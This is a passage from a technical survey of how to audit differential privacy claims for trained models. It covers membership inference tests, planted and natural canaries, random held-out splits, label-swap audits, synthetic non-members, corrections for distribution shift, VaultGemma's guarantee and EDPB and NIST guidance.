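Attacks can succeed on language models when the comparison is fair and the memorization is strong. With the developers' permission, researchers inserted artificial text sequences into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and used the same generator to produce other sequences that the model never saw. One attack compares the model's loss on a sequence with that of a second model. Its AUC was 0.54 for sequences repeated 10 times in training, 0.62 for 100 and 0.70 for 1,000. Word counts gave an AUC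 of 0.54, which is close to chance given the sample size. The difference between the word-count result and 0.70 is therefore good evidence of memorization, but text that appears 1,000 times is a poor guide to the risk for a document that appears once.

### What newer benchmarks have changed

Das and colleagues recommended testing attacks only on models whose developers drew the training data at random from a larger collection. Examples are the models released with DataComp, a collection of images and captions, and with its text counterpart, DataComp-LM. Researchers can then take the non-members from the unused part of the collection. If the developers filtered their training data, researchers have to apply the same filter to the non-members.

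*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets comparable groups from a single training run. Developers of open models often publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The members come from text that the model processed before a checkpoint, and the non-members come from text it processed afterward. Wang and colleagues argue that both groups come from the same distribution. This is reasonable if the developers shuffled the data before training, because the shuffle then assigns membership by chance, as coin flips would. They applied the method to Pythia and to OLMo, another family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It works for any model with public training data and saved checkpoints.

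*OLMo-Detect* (2026) covers nine types of text and three stages of OLMo 2's training, from pretraining to the later stages that refine the model. It argues that a random split matches members and non-members only as whole groups. It instead matches them on the features that existing attacks could exploit, and removes non-members that overlap too much with the training data. It also includes a deliberately mismatched version, so that researchers can check whether an attack responds to distribution shift.

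This design gives more control but brings back some of the risk that random splits avoid. Matching can remove only the differences that the creators thought to measure, and filtering non-members is what distorted the Pile's random split. A blind classifier is therefore still needed as a check, although a score near chance would not rule out a difference that a better classifier could find. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), another study of OLMo 2, notes that most attacks still score near chance when members and non-members come from the same distribution, and cites this as a reason to assign membership at random.

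## Which deployed models this leaves out

An interventional audit requires randomly choosing which examples to include before training, so only someone who controls at least part of the training data at that stage can run one. Developers can do this for every model they train. A regulator, customer or member of the public who comes to the model after release cannot, even with its weights and a large computing budget. The main exception is a model such as Pythia, whose developers split their data at random and published the split.

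### What each kind of access allows

| Access | Who usually has it | What they can run | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and many training runs | Developers of small models | Multi-Run audit | ε of the training algorithm |
| Training data and one training run | Any developer, before training | One-Run audit | ε of the training algorithm |
| Part of the training data | Hospitals or companies that contribute data | One-Run audit with their own canaries | ε of the training algorithm, usually with a weaker attack |
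| Source code | Developers, and outsiders if the code is public | Tests of the code on tiny datasets | Errors in the code |
| Weights of the finished model | Anyone, if the developer releases them | Attacks on the model, or an audit of further training | Particular leaks, or ε of the further training |
| Answers to queries | Customers and the public | Attacks that need only answers | Particular leaks |

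More access to the finished model makes attacks stronger, but it does not by itself let an auditor bound ε. A hospital that supplied 1 percent of the training data can bound ε if it flipped coins to choose which records to send, but a person with all the weights cannot do so without that kind of randomization.

Cebere and colleagues call the result an "accountability gap", in which outsiders are least able to evaluate the systems that pose the greatest privacy risks. Training a large model takes thousands of GPU days on data pipelines that are hard to change, so usually only the provider can intervene in training. Researchers and regulators need the provider's cooperation. Without it, they can typically collect only the model's answers and some known members and non-members, such as old and new Wikipedia pages. Differences between these two groups can look like leakage.

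### What Google tested on VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter language model whose weights anyone can download. As Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues explain in *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained it with DP-SGD from the start, on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2. The proven privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), not a person. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. For a text that appears in seven sequences, the general rule for groups gives only ε ≤ 14, with δ rising to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. For a person who appears in hundreds of documents, the rule gives no useful limit on what the model reveals from all of them together.

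Sinha and colleagues report only one empirical privacy test, which measures memorization. They took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They also counted near matches, with an edit distance of up to 10 percent. They found no memorization in VaultGemma but found some in every Gemma model trained without DP. They describe no canaries and no membership inference attack.

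A test like this can miss privacy leaks, because a model may reveal that it trained on a text without being able to reproduce it. The test also sampled only a million of about 12.7 billion training sequences. Even if the sample was random, finding no matches is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a memorization rate as high as 3 in a million, or about 38,000 sequences. The DP proof makes widespread memorization unlikely, but only if the software is correct.

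Google could have checked the software with a One-Run audit. Ten thousand canary sequences would have made up less than a millionth of the training data. However, the resulting bound would have been far below 2. By a standard approximation, DP-SGD with sampling rate q, noise σ and T steps behaves, except in very rare outcomes, like a Gaussian algorithm with

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per batch, so q is about 1 in 24,500 and μ is about 0.05. An attacker who saw every step, but did not know which sequences were in each batch, would guess a canary's coin flip correctly only about 51 percent of the time. The proven ε of 2 comes from outcomes too rare for an audit to observe. An audit could therefore expose a serious mistake, such as missing noise, but could not confirm that the guarantee is tight.

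Google wrote some of the training program specifically for this model, which left room for mistakes. The clipping and noise code came from JAX Privacy, an open-source library, but the team built its own random batch selection into the data loader. It also split each batch into 64 parts and added noise to each part separately. Outsiders can download the finished model, but they can no longer add canaries to the run that produced it.

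### Other runs, later stages and trusted developers

An outsider could train a substitute model with canaries. If the outsider has the original code and settings, this is a valid test of the algorithm, because a violation in any run refutes the claimed ε. The test does not show what the released model memorized. Without the original code, the outsider is auditing a different algorithm.

A faithful substitute is also expensive to train. Google used 2,048 TPU chips to train VaultGemma, which is small by current standards. A smaller substitute costs less, but auditing it may miss errors that arise only at full scale, for example when a program combines partial batches from many chips.

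Anyone with the weights can instead continue training the model on new data with randomized canaries. Mitchell and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Gemma 3 on Enron emails. Their audit measures leakage from the fine-tuning data but cannot measure leakage from Gemma 3's original training data. Privacy guarantees for fine-tuning also cover only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that these guarantees can create a false sense of security, because a model may have memorized personal information before fine-tuning, and private fine-tuning does not erase it.

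Outsiders can also ask the developer to run an audit and publish the result. They then have to trust that the developer flipped the coins fairly, trained on the right canaries and did not repeat the audit until the result looked good. A developer who wants a low leakage estimate can choose a weak attack or quietly remove the canaries before training.

An independent auditor could reduce the need to trust the developer by creating the canaries, flipping a coin to decide whether to include each one, and giving the developer only the included ones. If the auditor could later tell the included canaries from the excluded ones, that would be strong evidence of leakage, since the developer never had the excluded ones. Failure to tell them apart would prove much less, because the developer might have removed the canaries on purpose, or an ordinary filter for strange or duplicate text might have caught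 them. Data owners can attempt something similar without the developer's cooperation by planting random strings in their documents before anyone collects them.

### A private algorithm and a private model

Customers and regulators usually want to know about one released model, but ε is a property of the training algorithm, not of any one model it produces. *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) explains that calling a model ε-DP is shorthand for saying that an ε-DP algorithm produced it.

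An algorithm that protects privacy poorly can still produce a harmless model. The "All or Nothing" algorithm, for example, has infinite ε but usually publishes nothing. An algorithm can also satisfy its privacy guarantee and produce a model that reproduces a text found in thousands of training sequences, because the guarantee covers one sequence at a time.

Auditors make canaries easy to detect, which suits a test of a DP claim. But a hospital that contributes to a shared model wants to know how much the model reveals about its actual patients, and Kazmi and colleagues point out that artificial canaries cannot measure this.

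The hospital could randomize its real records instead, but it would have to withhold about half of those it audits, which it can't do after training. Kazmi and colleagues note that such audits typically need to withhold more examples than a test set contains. Their own method audits "the end-model, not the training algorithm" by comparing real records with synthetic ones, but it estimates privacy loss instead of giving a valid lower bound.

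*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of artificial secrets ("canaries") in fine-tuning data, warns against treating its measurements as privacy guarantees for natural records. Canary results may overstate or understate the privacy risk to those records. A strange canary is often easier to detect than a typical record, but a model may memorize a real address that appears on hundreds of web pages more strongly than a canary that appears once in its training data.

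### Checking the code without training a model

An outsider who has the training code can look for errors without repeating the training. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, developed a test for this purpose. They call it "gray-box" because the tester sees how the program uses its noise functions but does not need to inspect the functions themselves. The test has three steps:

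1. Run the program on a small dataset. Record the input, settings and output of every noise function, along with the state of the random number generator.
2. Run the program on a neighboring dataset. Whenever it calls a noise function, record the new input but return the output from the first run, and reset the random number generator to match.
3. Compare the two runs.

In a correct DP program, private data affects the rest of the program only through the noise functions. Since the second run reuses the outputs of those functions from the first, everything outside them should be identical in both runs. Any difference means private data has reached code that should not depend on it. The inputs to the noise functions may differ, but by no more than the limit used to set the amount of noise.

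For example, a program might count records, double the count and add noise set as if one record could change the result by at most 1. On datasets of three and four records, the noise function receives 6 and 8. These differ by 2, so the test reports an error and identifies the call where it occurred, which a Multi-Run audit doesn't do.

This version of the test assumes that the noise functions work correctly. If a tester does not trust one of them, an extended version runs that function many times on the two recorded inputs and estimates its privacy loss from the outputs. It also avoids repeating the whole program.

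Cebere, Erb and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. Some were severe:

- Synthcity, a library for synthetic data, could set its noise to zero under certain settings and release the true value.
- The synthetic data engine of the company MOSTLY AI sometimes ran two private calculations on the same column but counted the privacy cost of only one.
- Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, used the exact size of the dataset to set a training parameter, although the size can reveal whether one record is present.

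The researchers consider the Opacus error a violation for small datasets, and someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. They also describe an error in SmartNoise SQL that did not weaken privacy but made the program overestimate its privacy loss.

The test found no violations in JAX Privacy. This is some reassurance about VaultGemma, but the test does not cover the batch selection that Google wrote for that model. Passing also does not prove the code correct, because the test covers only the datasets and program paths that the tester tried, and it could miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

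A code test also cannot show that the developer used the same code to train the released model. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could help because they can show, without revealing the data, that a computation followed a stated algorithm. As Cebere, Erb and colleagues explain, they do not show that the algorithm's claimed guarantee is correct, so an outsider would need both the proof and the code test.

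### What official texts ask for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a reason to claim that their models are anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains how they should assess such claims. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, someone using reasonable means would have an insignificant chance of extracting that person's personal data from the model itself or obtaining it through queries.

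Regulators are to base their assessment largely on evidence from the developer. This can include how the developer selected its data, whether it used DP, reports of code reviews, and the results of attacks such as membership inference. The records should ideally show who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. The EDPB acknowledges that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If a regulator cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

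Placing the burden of proof on developers partly makes up for regulators' lack of access. However, the Opinion does not call for randomized membership, so a developer could submit a membership inference test that compares old documents with new ones, and its score would be hard to interpret. A regulator can ask how the developer chose the non-members and look for flaws in the tests, but cannot obtain a One-Run audit if the developer never randomized any data. Customers and people whose data was used in training may receive a description of the safeguards and remaining risks, but they usually cannot verify it.

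The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 for organizations that want to evaluate DP software. The guidelines give the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. They arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common mistakes in putting DP into practice. They can help a customer ask better questions, but a customer who cannot see the code or influence the training data still cannot audit the answers.

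The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a July 2026 draft, come closer to describing an audit. The draft's test is whether an inference about a person depends on that person's own records. If nobody can trace how the inference arises, the draft suggests comparing the anonymization process's output from the original data with its output when that person's records are left out. If the inference works only with the first output, that output relates to the person. The public consultation ends on October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

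These two datasets are neighbors under differential privacy (DP). Because training is usually random, comparing the models reliably requires many training runs on each dataset, which amounts to a Multi-Run audit for one person. Only someone with the original data and training process can do this.

If the original data no longer exist, the EDPB offers a weaker alternative. A developer can argue that the inference did not depend on the person's records by showing that it could have come from general knowledge or information about the wider population. An outsider can sometimes check whether such a source exists, but the model may still have learned the fact from the person's private record.

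The draft also says that promptly deleting the original data can count in a developer's favor when regulators weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. Deletion prevents later leaks of the dataset itself, but it also makes it impossible to retrain the model without one person's records. The EDPB tells developers to document the anonymization process and its tests, but this documentation cannot replace randomization if they did not randomize membership before training.

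## Audits that find randomness or matching data after training

Chance sometimes decides what goes into a model's training data without any auditor arranging it. A developer may have split the data at random, or a document may contain a randomly generated string. An auditor who finds such randomness after training can use it in place of coin flips. If there is none, the auditor can generate labels or whole records that resemble the real ones, but the result then depends on how closely they match.

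### Random held-out splits

Developers usually set some data aside to test a model. If they chose this test set at random, an auditor can pair random training examples with random test examples and use an attack to guess which example in each pair the model trained on. Both examples in a pair were equally likely to be the one used for training, so this is the paired version of a One-Run audit, and the proof by Steinke and colleagues applies. The auditor needs only the finished model and examples from both sets.

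The split must be random for individual records, with no later filtering of one side and no later training on the test data. Benchmark creators often call a test set "IID" (independent and identically distributed) when they mean it to match the training data, but the label does not guarantee a random split. Cebere and colleagues examined iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Its "IID" test set comes from cameras that also supplied training images. Even so, classifiers with no access to an audited model told the two sets apart with an AUC of up to 0.847. The sets differed in which animals appeared and how far they stood from the camera, among other things. A standard audit would report these differences as leakage.

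With a truly random split of iWildCam, an audit could instead underestimate leakage, because the cameras take sequences of nearly identical frames. Suppose a camera takes ten frames of one deer and the split puts nine in the training set. A model that memorized the nine will also have a low loss on the tenth, so an attack can hardly tell it from the others. The audit is still valid, but it may detect almost no leakage from a model that memorizes heavily. Assigning whole sequences at random would avoid this, although the bound would then apply to a sequence and not to a single image.

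*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) describes an experiment on this effect. It collects families of near-duplicates from news and Wikipedia text and creates others by transforming CIFAR images. It then trains many models on the same background data, randomizing whether each exact target record is present. An auditor with only one finished model cannot do this and has to search the data for near-duplicates instead.

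Cebere and colleagues suggest using non-members that the developer did not have when training the model. This prevents a developer who knows the test examples in advance from training on them, which would hide leakage. However, data from another source or a later date usually differs from the training data, and the auditor then has to correct for the difference.

### Strings that were random from the start

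Web pages and computer code contain many strings that look random, such as cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (fixed-length codes computed from a file). In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use these strings as canaries that nobody had to insert. For example, a web page about children's crafts in their data includes an image whose filename is a 32-character hash. Any other hash could have appeared there, so an auditor can generate as many alternatives as needed.

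The audit has four steps:

1. Find m such identifiers in the training data.
2. For each one, generate c − 1 random strings in the same format and put each into a copy of the surrounding text.
3. Rank the c versions by how strongly the model's predictions suggest that it trained on them.
4. Count how many of the real identifiers rank among the top r in their sets.

If training satisfies pure DP for replacing one example with another, a real identifier ranks in the top r with probability at most

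r · e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε).

For r = 1, this is the limit that Mahloujifar and colleagues derived for guessing among several alternatives. Their auditor chooses one alternative at random before training, while here the software that produced the identifier has already made the choice.

Rossi and colleagues tested this audit by fine-tuning Pythia models with DP-SGD on text containing 197 identifiers. The table shows average bounds for the 1-billion-parameter model at δ = 10⁻⁴ and r = 1.

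| Proven ε | 1 alternative | 7 alternatives | 31 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| No DP | 0.98 | 2.33 | 3.78 |

More alternatives raised the bounds, but they also increased the allowance for δ, which grows with the total number of strings. The allowance covers up to 0.63 expected failures with 31 alternatives, compared with 0.04 with one. Reporting the better of two attacks, as Rossi and colleagues did, can inflate the bounds somewhat.

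These experiments show that the statistics work, but they are not audits of a privately pretrained language model. Rossi and colleagues had no open one to test, so they fine-tuned models themselves. To audit VaultGemma this way, an outsider would need to know which identifiers were in its training data.

Rossi and colleagues found about 30,600 identifiers in the Pile and 23,600 in Dolma, the training data for OLMo, although Dolma's creators had filtered it heavily. Searching trillions of tokens took about a week on a server with 128 processor cores. This is much less compute than retraining Pythia's largest model, which takes about 72,300 GPU hours.

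For models that had already finished pretraining, the audit addressed the simpler question of whether the model had trained on a given dataset. If it had not, the real identifiers should be spread evenly through the rankings. A classifier combined the scores of several attacks, and a statistical test checked the ranks of 100 identifiers from each dataset. All 31 tests on training data gave p-values of 0.0031 or less, and the seven tests on unseen data gave p-values of 0.066 or more.

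Seven tests are too few to establish a false positive rate of 1 percent. The signal was also very weak for OLMo, where each of the six attacks had an average AUC of about 0.50 on training identifiers, no higher than on unseen ones. The combined classifier may detect patterns that the single attacks miss, but p-values as low as 0.0001 are surprising when the individual attacks do no better than chance.

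The method assumes that the generated strings come from exactly the same distribution as the real ones. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings with the wrong mix of upper- and lowercase letters, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴ for data the model had never seen, which would have falsely indicated with near certainty that the developer had trained on it. Strings that were one or two characters too long or short affected the result much less.

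Finding the real identifiers also takes some judgment, because a search for hashes turns up strings that are not random, such as ones containing "0123456789". Rossi and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on the text alone and discarded any identifier that ranked unusually high or low among its alternatives. They did not filter the alternatives this way, so the remaining identifiers may differ slightly from them. They checked that the text-only classifiers ended up close to chance, which suggests that any difference is small.

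They also extended the idea to GSM8K, a set of school math problems that contains no hashes. They changed the numbers in a problem, for example from 48 friends to 46, and recalculated the answer. This gives many plausible alternatives. But a person chose 48, and people prefer some numbers to others, so if the original problem serves as the real identifier, nothing guarantees that the alternatives were as likely to be chosen.

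### Random text that data owners plant

Data owners can create this kind of randomness themselves if they act before they publish. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) consider an author or news organization that wants to convince a judge that a model was trained on its work. The evidence is convincing only if the test would rarely give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the work. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can show this for ordinary text and a large commercial model, because it would require retraining the model without the text.

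Random strings avoid the need for retraining. Suppose a news site draws a nine-digit number for each article and hides it in the page's code. After the model's release, the site computes the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model did not train on the article, its behavior has nothing to do with which number the site drew. Whatever the model is like, only k of the possible numbers can rank in the top k. With N possible numbers, the false positive rate is therefore at most

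k / N.

If the site makes an accusation only when the real number ranks in the top 1,000 of the billion possibilities, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The site can estimate the rank from a random sample of numbers instead of testing them all.

This argument requires that the owner draw the string uniformly at random and that publishing it not affect the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition by supposing that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction that other people wrote in response to the books.

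A meaningless string hidden in a page's code is unlikely to have this effect. Natural identifiers are more likely to have it, because people copy them for practical reasons. The hash of a popular software release may appear on thousands of pages, and a model can learn it from any of them. An audit that treats the hash as part of a single record may then overstate ε.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why unpublished drafts and later articles are poor substitutes for random alternatives. A final version is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model may give it a lower loss even if it was trained on neither, and later articles discuss later events. Even if the articles matched perfectly on average, testing one model on many of them would not show how often other models would produce a false alarm on a particular article. Suppose half of all possible training runs without a certain article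 produce a model that gives it a low loss, while the comparison articles always have a high loss. The estimated false positive rate would be zero, but the true rate for that article would be 50 percent. Drawing the target at random solves this problem because the owner would rarely draw the one string to which the model gives an unusually low loss by chance.

The test by Zhang and colleagues establishes membership but does not measure ε. An owner who planted hundreds of strings could get a lower bound on ε by applying the ranking theorem of Rossi and colleagues to them. The owner would not need to know whether the developer had collected every string, because guesses about a missing string would be no better than chance, which would lower the bound but leave it valid.

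Rossi and colleagues point out that developers could program their crawlers to skip hidden strings with no context. Hashes and web addresses are harder to remove because they are part of ordinary pages and code.

### Labels swapped after training

A label is often the only sensitive part of a record. An advertising company may consider it harmless to reveal which advertisement it showed a person, but not whether that person clicked on it. Label DP protects only the label and treats everything else in the record as public.

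Kalemaj and colleagues audit this guarantee without changing the training data:

1. Train the model on the original records and labels.
2. Use a separate proxy model to estimate the probability of each possible label for every record, and draw a substitute label from these probabilities.
3. Flip a fair coin for each record. Show the attacker the training label if it lands heads and the substitute if it lands tails.
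4. Let the attacker use the audited model to guess which kind of label each one is, or abstain.
5. Convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound, as in a One-Run audit.

The coin flips happen after training, so they cannot affect the audited model. They can still replace the usual coin flips if the substitute label has the same distribution as the real label, given the rest of the record. Then someone without the model cannot tell a real label from a substitute, so any success above 50 percent comes from the model.

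For example, if people similar to a user click on an advertisement 3 percent of the time, the proxy model should draw "click" for that user with a probability of 3 percent. Both labels will usually be "no click", in which case the attacker can learn nothing from them. The attack therefore gives more weight to labels to which the proxy model assigns a low probability.

Kalemaj and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for imperfect proxies. Let τ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two label distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of labels. The theorem replaces the claimed trade-off curve f with

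g(s) = f(min(1, s + τ)).

With τ = 0.05, an attack with an FPR of 1 percent may do as well as the original curve allows at 6 percent. This can weaken the bound considerably, and auditors seldom know τ. Kalemaj and colleagues recommend setting τ to zero if the proxy is the best available model for the task, reasoning that the attacker could not tell the proxy's labels from real ones.

They tested several methods for training with Label DP on CIFAR-10 images and on advertising data from the company Criteo. The table gives the range of average bounds across these methods.

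| Proven ε | CIFAR-10 | Criteo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Not tested | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.43–0.90 | 0.34–0.61 |
| 2 | Not tested | 0.52–0.75 |
| 4 | Not tested | 1.04–1.28 |
| 8 | Not tested | 1.26–1.48 |
| 10 | 1.86–2.22 | Not tested |
| No DP | 2.13–2.53 | 1.31–1.60 |

The results were similar to those of a membership inference attack that compared training records with held-out ones. The bounds were also fairly tight at ε = 1, but not at higher values. Kalemaj and colleagues tried 100 numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, but they obtained similar results with a fixed number.

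The assumption that τ = 0 is more convincing for clicks than for images, because nobody can tell from an advertisement whether a particular person clicked on it. But if the proxy model labels a clear picture of a dog as a cat, anyone who sees the picture can tell that the label is a substitute. The audited model's output may also reveal the substitution, because the model has learned what dogs look like from other pictures. The audit would then count ordinary learning as leakage. None of the average bounds in the table exceeded the proven ε, so there is no sign of a large error, but this comparison would not detect a bound inflated to 2 when the proven ε is 10.

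The same game works in principle for any part of a record, or all of it, but Kalemaj and colleagues limited their experiments to labels because classifiers already predict labels. A company that regularly updates its model can use an earlier version as the proxy and audit the labels of newer data without training anything extra. Substituting whole records would require a second model that can generate realistic images, emails or medical histories. A label audit cannot show whether a model reveals that someone's record was in the training data, because both versions of the game use the same records.

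### Generated non-members

PANORAMIA, the method by Kazmi and colleagues, does generate whole records, so a hospital that contributed training data does not have to withhold any. It works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on some of the known members, and use it to produce synthetic non-members.
2. Train a baseline classifier to tell the remaining members from the synthetic records without using the audited model.
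3. Train an attack on the same task, but also give it the audited model's loss on each record.
4. Flip a coin to choose either a real or a synthetic record for each place in a test set, and count the correct "member" guesses by the baseline and by the attack.
5. Convert both results to the scale of ε and subtract the baseline's value from the attack's.

The analysis assumes that the generator is c-close to the real data. This means that for every possible record x,

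P_generator(x) ≥ e^(−c) · P_real(x).

The condition works in one direction only. The generator may produce some obvious fakes, as long as it doesn't make any realistic record too rare. That is enough because the audit counts only "member" guesses. A record that looks real is then genuine with probability at most e^c/(1 + e^c) when real and synthetic records are equally common. If the audited model satisfies ε-DP, seeing it can raise this limit to

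e^(c+ε) / (1 + e^(c+ε)).

The baseline gives a lower bound on c, and the attack gives a lower bound on c + ε. Subtracting the first from the second does not give a lower bound on ε, because c may be larger than the baseline's bound. Suppose the baseline shows c ≥ 2.44 and the attack shows c + ε ≥ 3.60, so PANORAMIA reports 1.16. If c is really 3.60, a model with ε = 0 could produce the same result. Kazmi and colleagues acknowledge this as a major limitation and say the measure is close to a lower bound only when the baseline is strong.

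The PANORAMIA paper compares its method with a One-Run audit that used real non-members and no specially designed canaries. The table shows averages for some of the image classifiers and for GPT-2, a small language model.

| Audited model | Baseline | Attack | PANORAMIA's estimate | One-Run audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, 20 epochs | 2.44 | 2.76 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| ResNet101, 100 epochs | 2.44 | 3.60 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
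| Wide ResNet, 300 epochs | 2.44 | 5.98 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| ResNet18, DP with ε = 10 | 2.44 | 2.70 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| ResNet18, DP with ε = 2 | 2.44 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, 37 epochs | 3.62 | 3.85 | 0.22 | 2.82 |
| GPT-2, 150 epochs | 3.62 | 6.02 | 2.40 | 5.73 |

PANORAMIA's estimates rose with longer training, as expected. They were slightly below the One-Run results for images and much lower for text, and for tabular data they varied too much to be informative. PANORAMIA could also use more test records than the One-Run audit, which was limited by its supply of real non-members. With more records, PANORAMIA's estimate for the ResNet101 trained for 100 epochs rose to 2.62, compared with 2.23 for the One-Run audit.

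The baseline column shows how much of the signal did not come from the audited model. A value of 2.44 means that a classifier given only the images could identify some of the real ones with about 92 percent accuracy. In the audit of the private model with ε = 2, the attack did worse than the baseline even though it also had the model's loss. An estimate of zero may therefore result from a poorly trained attack or from a lack of leakage.

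Cebere and colleagues tried to reproduce the CIFAR-10 experiments in 2026. They used an independent image model to convert the real and synthetic images into numerical descriptions, then trained several classifiers on them. Every classifier separated the two groups, with AUCs of about 0.915 to 0.975. The synthetic images looked realistic to people but had almost no overlap with the real ones. They conclude that without an appropriate correction, an audit with these images would mainly measure the generator's flaws.

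PANORAMIA subtracts a baseline, so this finding does not prove that its published estimates are wrong. Their agreement with the One-Run results is some evidence that the baseline for images was adequate. But an auditor who needs PANORAMIA will usually have no real non-members, so cannot make this comparison. If a stronger classifier could distinguish real images from generated ones better than the baseline did, part of the reported leakage may come from the generator.

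Generated text resembled real data more closely. When Cebere and colleagues followed PANORAMIA's procedure for Wikipedia text, their classifiers separated real from synthetic passages with AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.68. Kazmi and colleagues' baseline was nevertheless higher for text than for images. Both results can hold because the AUC averages over all passages, while c depends on the passages that are easiest to recognize, so a generator can have a low AUC and still have a large c.

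Synthetic records can also lack the connections found among real ones. The Enron emails contain long threads in which people quote one another and repeat the same names, headers and phrases. A generator that writes each email separately may imitate the style of a single message without reproducing these connections. Cebere and colleagues consider it an open problem to generate records that match real ones both individually and as a group.

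## Audits that correct for differences between members and non-members

An auditor who has neither random assignment nor closely matching non-members can still measure how members and non-members differ and correct for the difference. Cebere and colleagues' version, the Zero-Run audit, takes a finished model, some known members and some known non-members, and gives a lower bound on ε or μ. The bound is valid only if the auditor does not underestimate how well the examples' features alone reveal membership. Two other methods use the same kind of data but make different assumptions and offer weaker guarantees.

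### Treating the difference as a second leak

The log-odds that an example is a member are the sum of the evidence in its content and the evidence from the model. An auditor who knew every example's propensity score π(x) could therefore work out how much of an attack's success the content explains. The strength of the evidence in the content is

ε_DS(x) = |ln( π(x) / (1 − π(x)) )|,

where DS stands for distribution shift. It is 0 for a propensity of 0.5, 1.39 for 0.8 or 0.2, and 4.6 for 0.99.

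The global correction in a Zero-Run audit treats distribution shift as a second algorithm that leaks the same secret. This imaginary algorithm takes the list of membership labels and puts out the examples, drawing each one from the member or the non-member distribution according to its label. The training algorithm then puts out the model. The auditor sees both outputs, and under DP the losses of two algorithms run on the same secret add up. If training satisfies pure DP with parameter ε, and every propensity lies between η and 1 − η, the two algorithms together satisfy pure DP with

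ε_total = ε + ln( (1 − η) / η ).

The auditor applies an ordinary One-Run test to the guesses, which gives a lower bound on ε_total, and subtracts the last term from this bound. For propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, that term is 1.39.

Suppose an attack guesses 920 of 1,000 examples correctly. The One-Run test then certifies ε_total ≥ 2.25, and subtracting the penalty of 1.39 gives a lower bound of 0.86 on the model's own ε. With 800 correct guesses, the test would certify only ε_total ≥ 1.25. This is less than the penalty, so the audit would give no positive lower bound on the model's own ε.

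For Gaussian DP, the squares of the μ parameters add instead, so μ_total = √(μ² + μ_DS²). Propensities between 0.2 and 0.8 correspond to μ_DS = 1.68, so if μ_total is 2, then μ is 1.08.

A few examples may have propensities outside the chosen range. The correction can account for them by adding their share to δ, but only if they are very rare, because a One-Run audit must allow for more failures as the number of examples grows. With 1,000 examples and a share of one in 1,000 outside the range, the auditor must allow for two expected failures.

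PANORAMIA's analysis is a special case of this correction in which the constant c is the penalty. The main drawback is that the same penalty applies to every example. If most propensities are close to 0.5 and a few are 0.8, the auditor still subtracts 1.39.

### Correcting each guess separately

The pointwise correction charges each example only for its own propensity. If training satisfies pure DP, a guess about example x is right with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε − ε_DS(x))). The auditor keeps each guess with probability

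b(x) = (1 + e^(−ε − ε_DS(x))) / (1 + e^(−ε))

and randomly discards the rest. Multiplying the two expressions gives e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the limit for a fair coin. A guess that is both right and kept is therefore no more likely than a right guess in a One-Run audit, whatever the propensity, and the same binomial test applies.

To test a whole trade-off curve, the auditor needs a stricter rule, b(x) = e^(−ε_DS(x)), which works for curves of any shape. The table shows both rules applied to four examples, with ε = 1 as the claim being tested in the pure DP case.

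| Propensity | Best accuracy from content alone | Highest accuracy with a model of ε = 1 | Chance of keeping a guess, pure DP | Chance of keeping a guess, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 80% | 91% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 92% | 80% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.6% | 73% | 1% |

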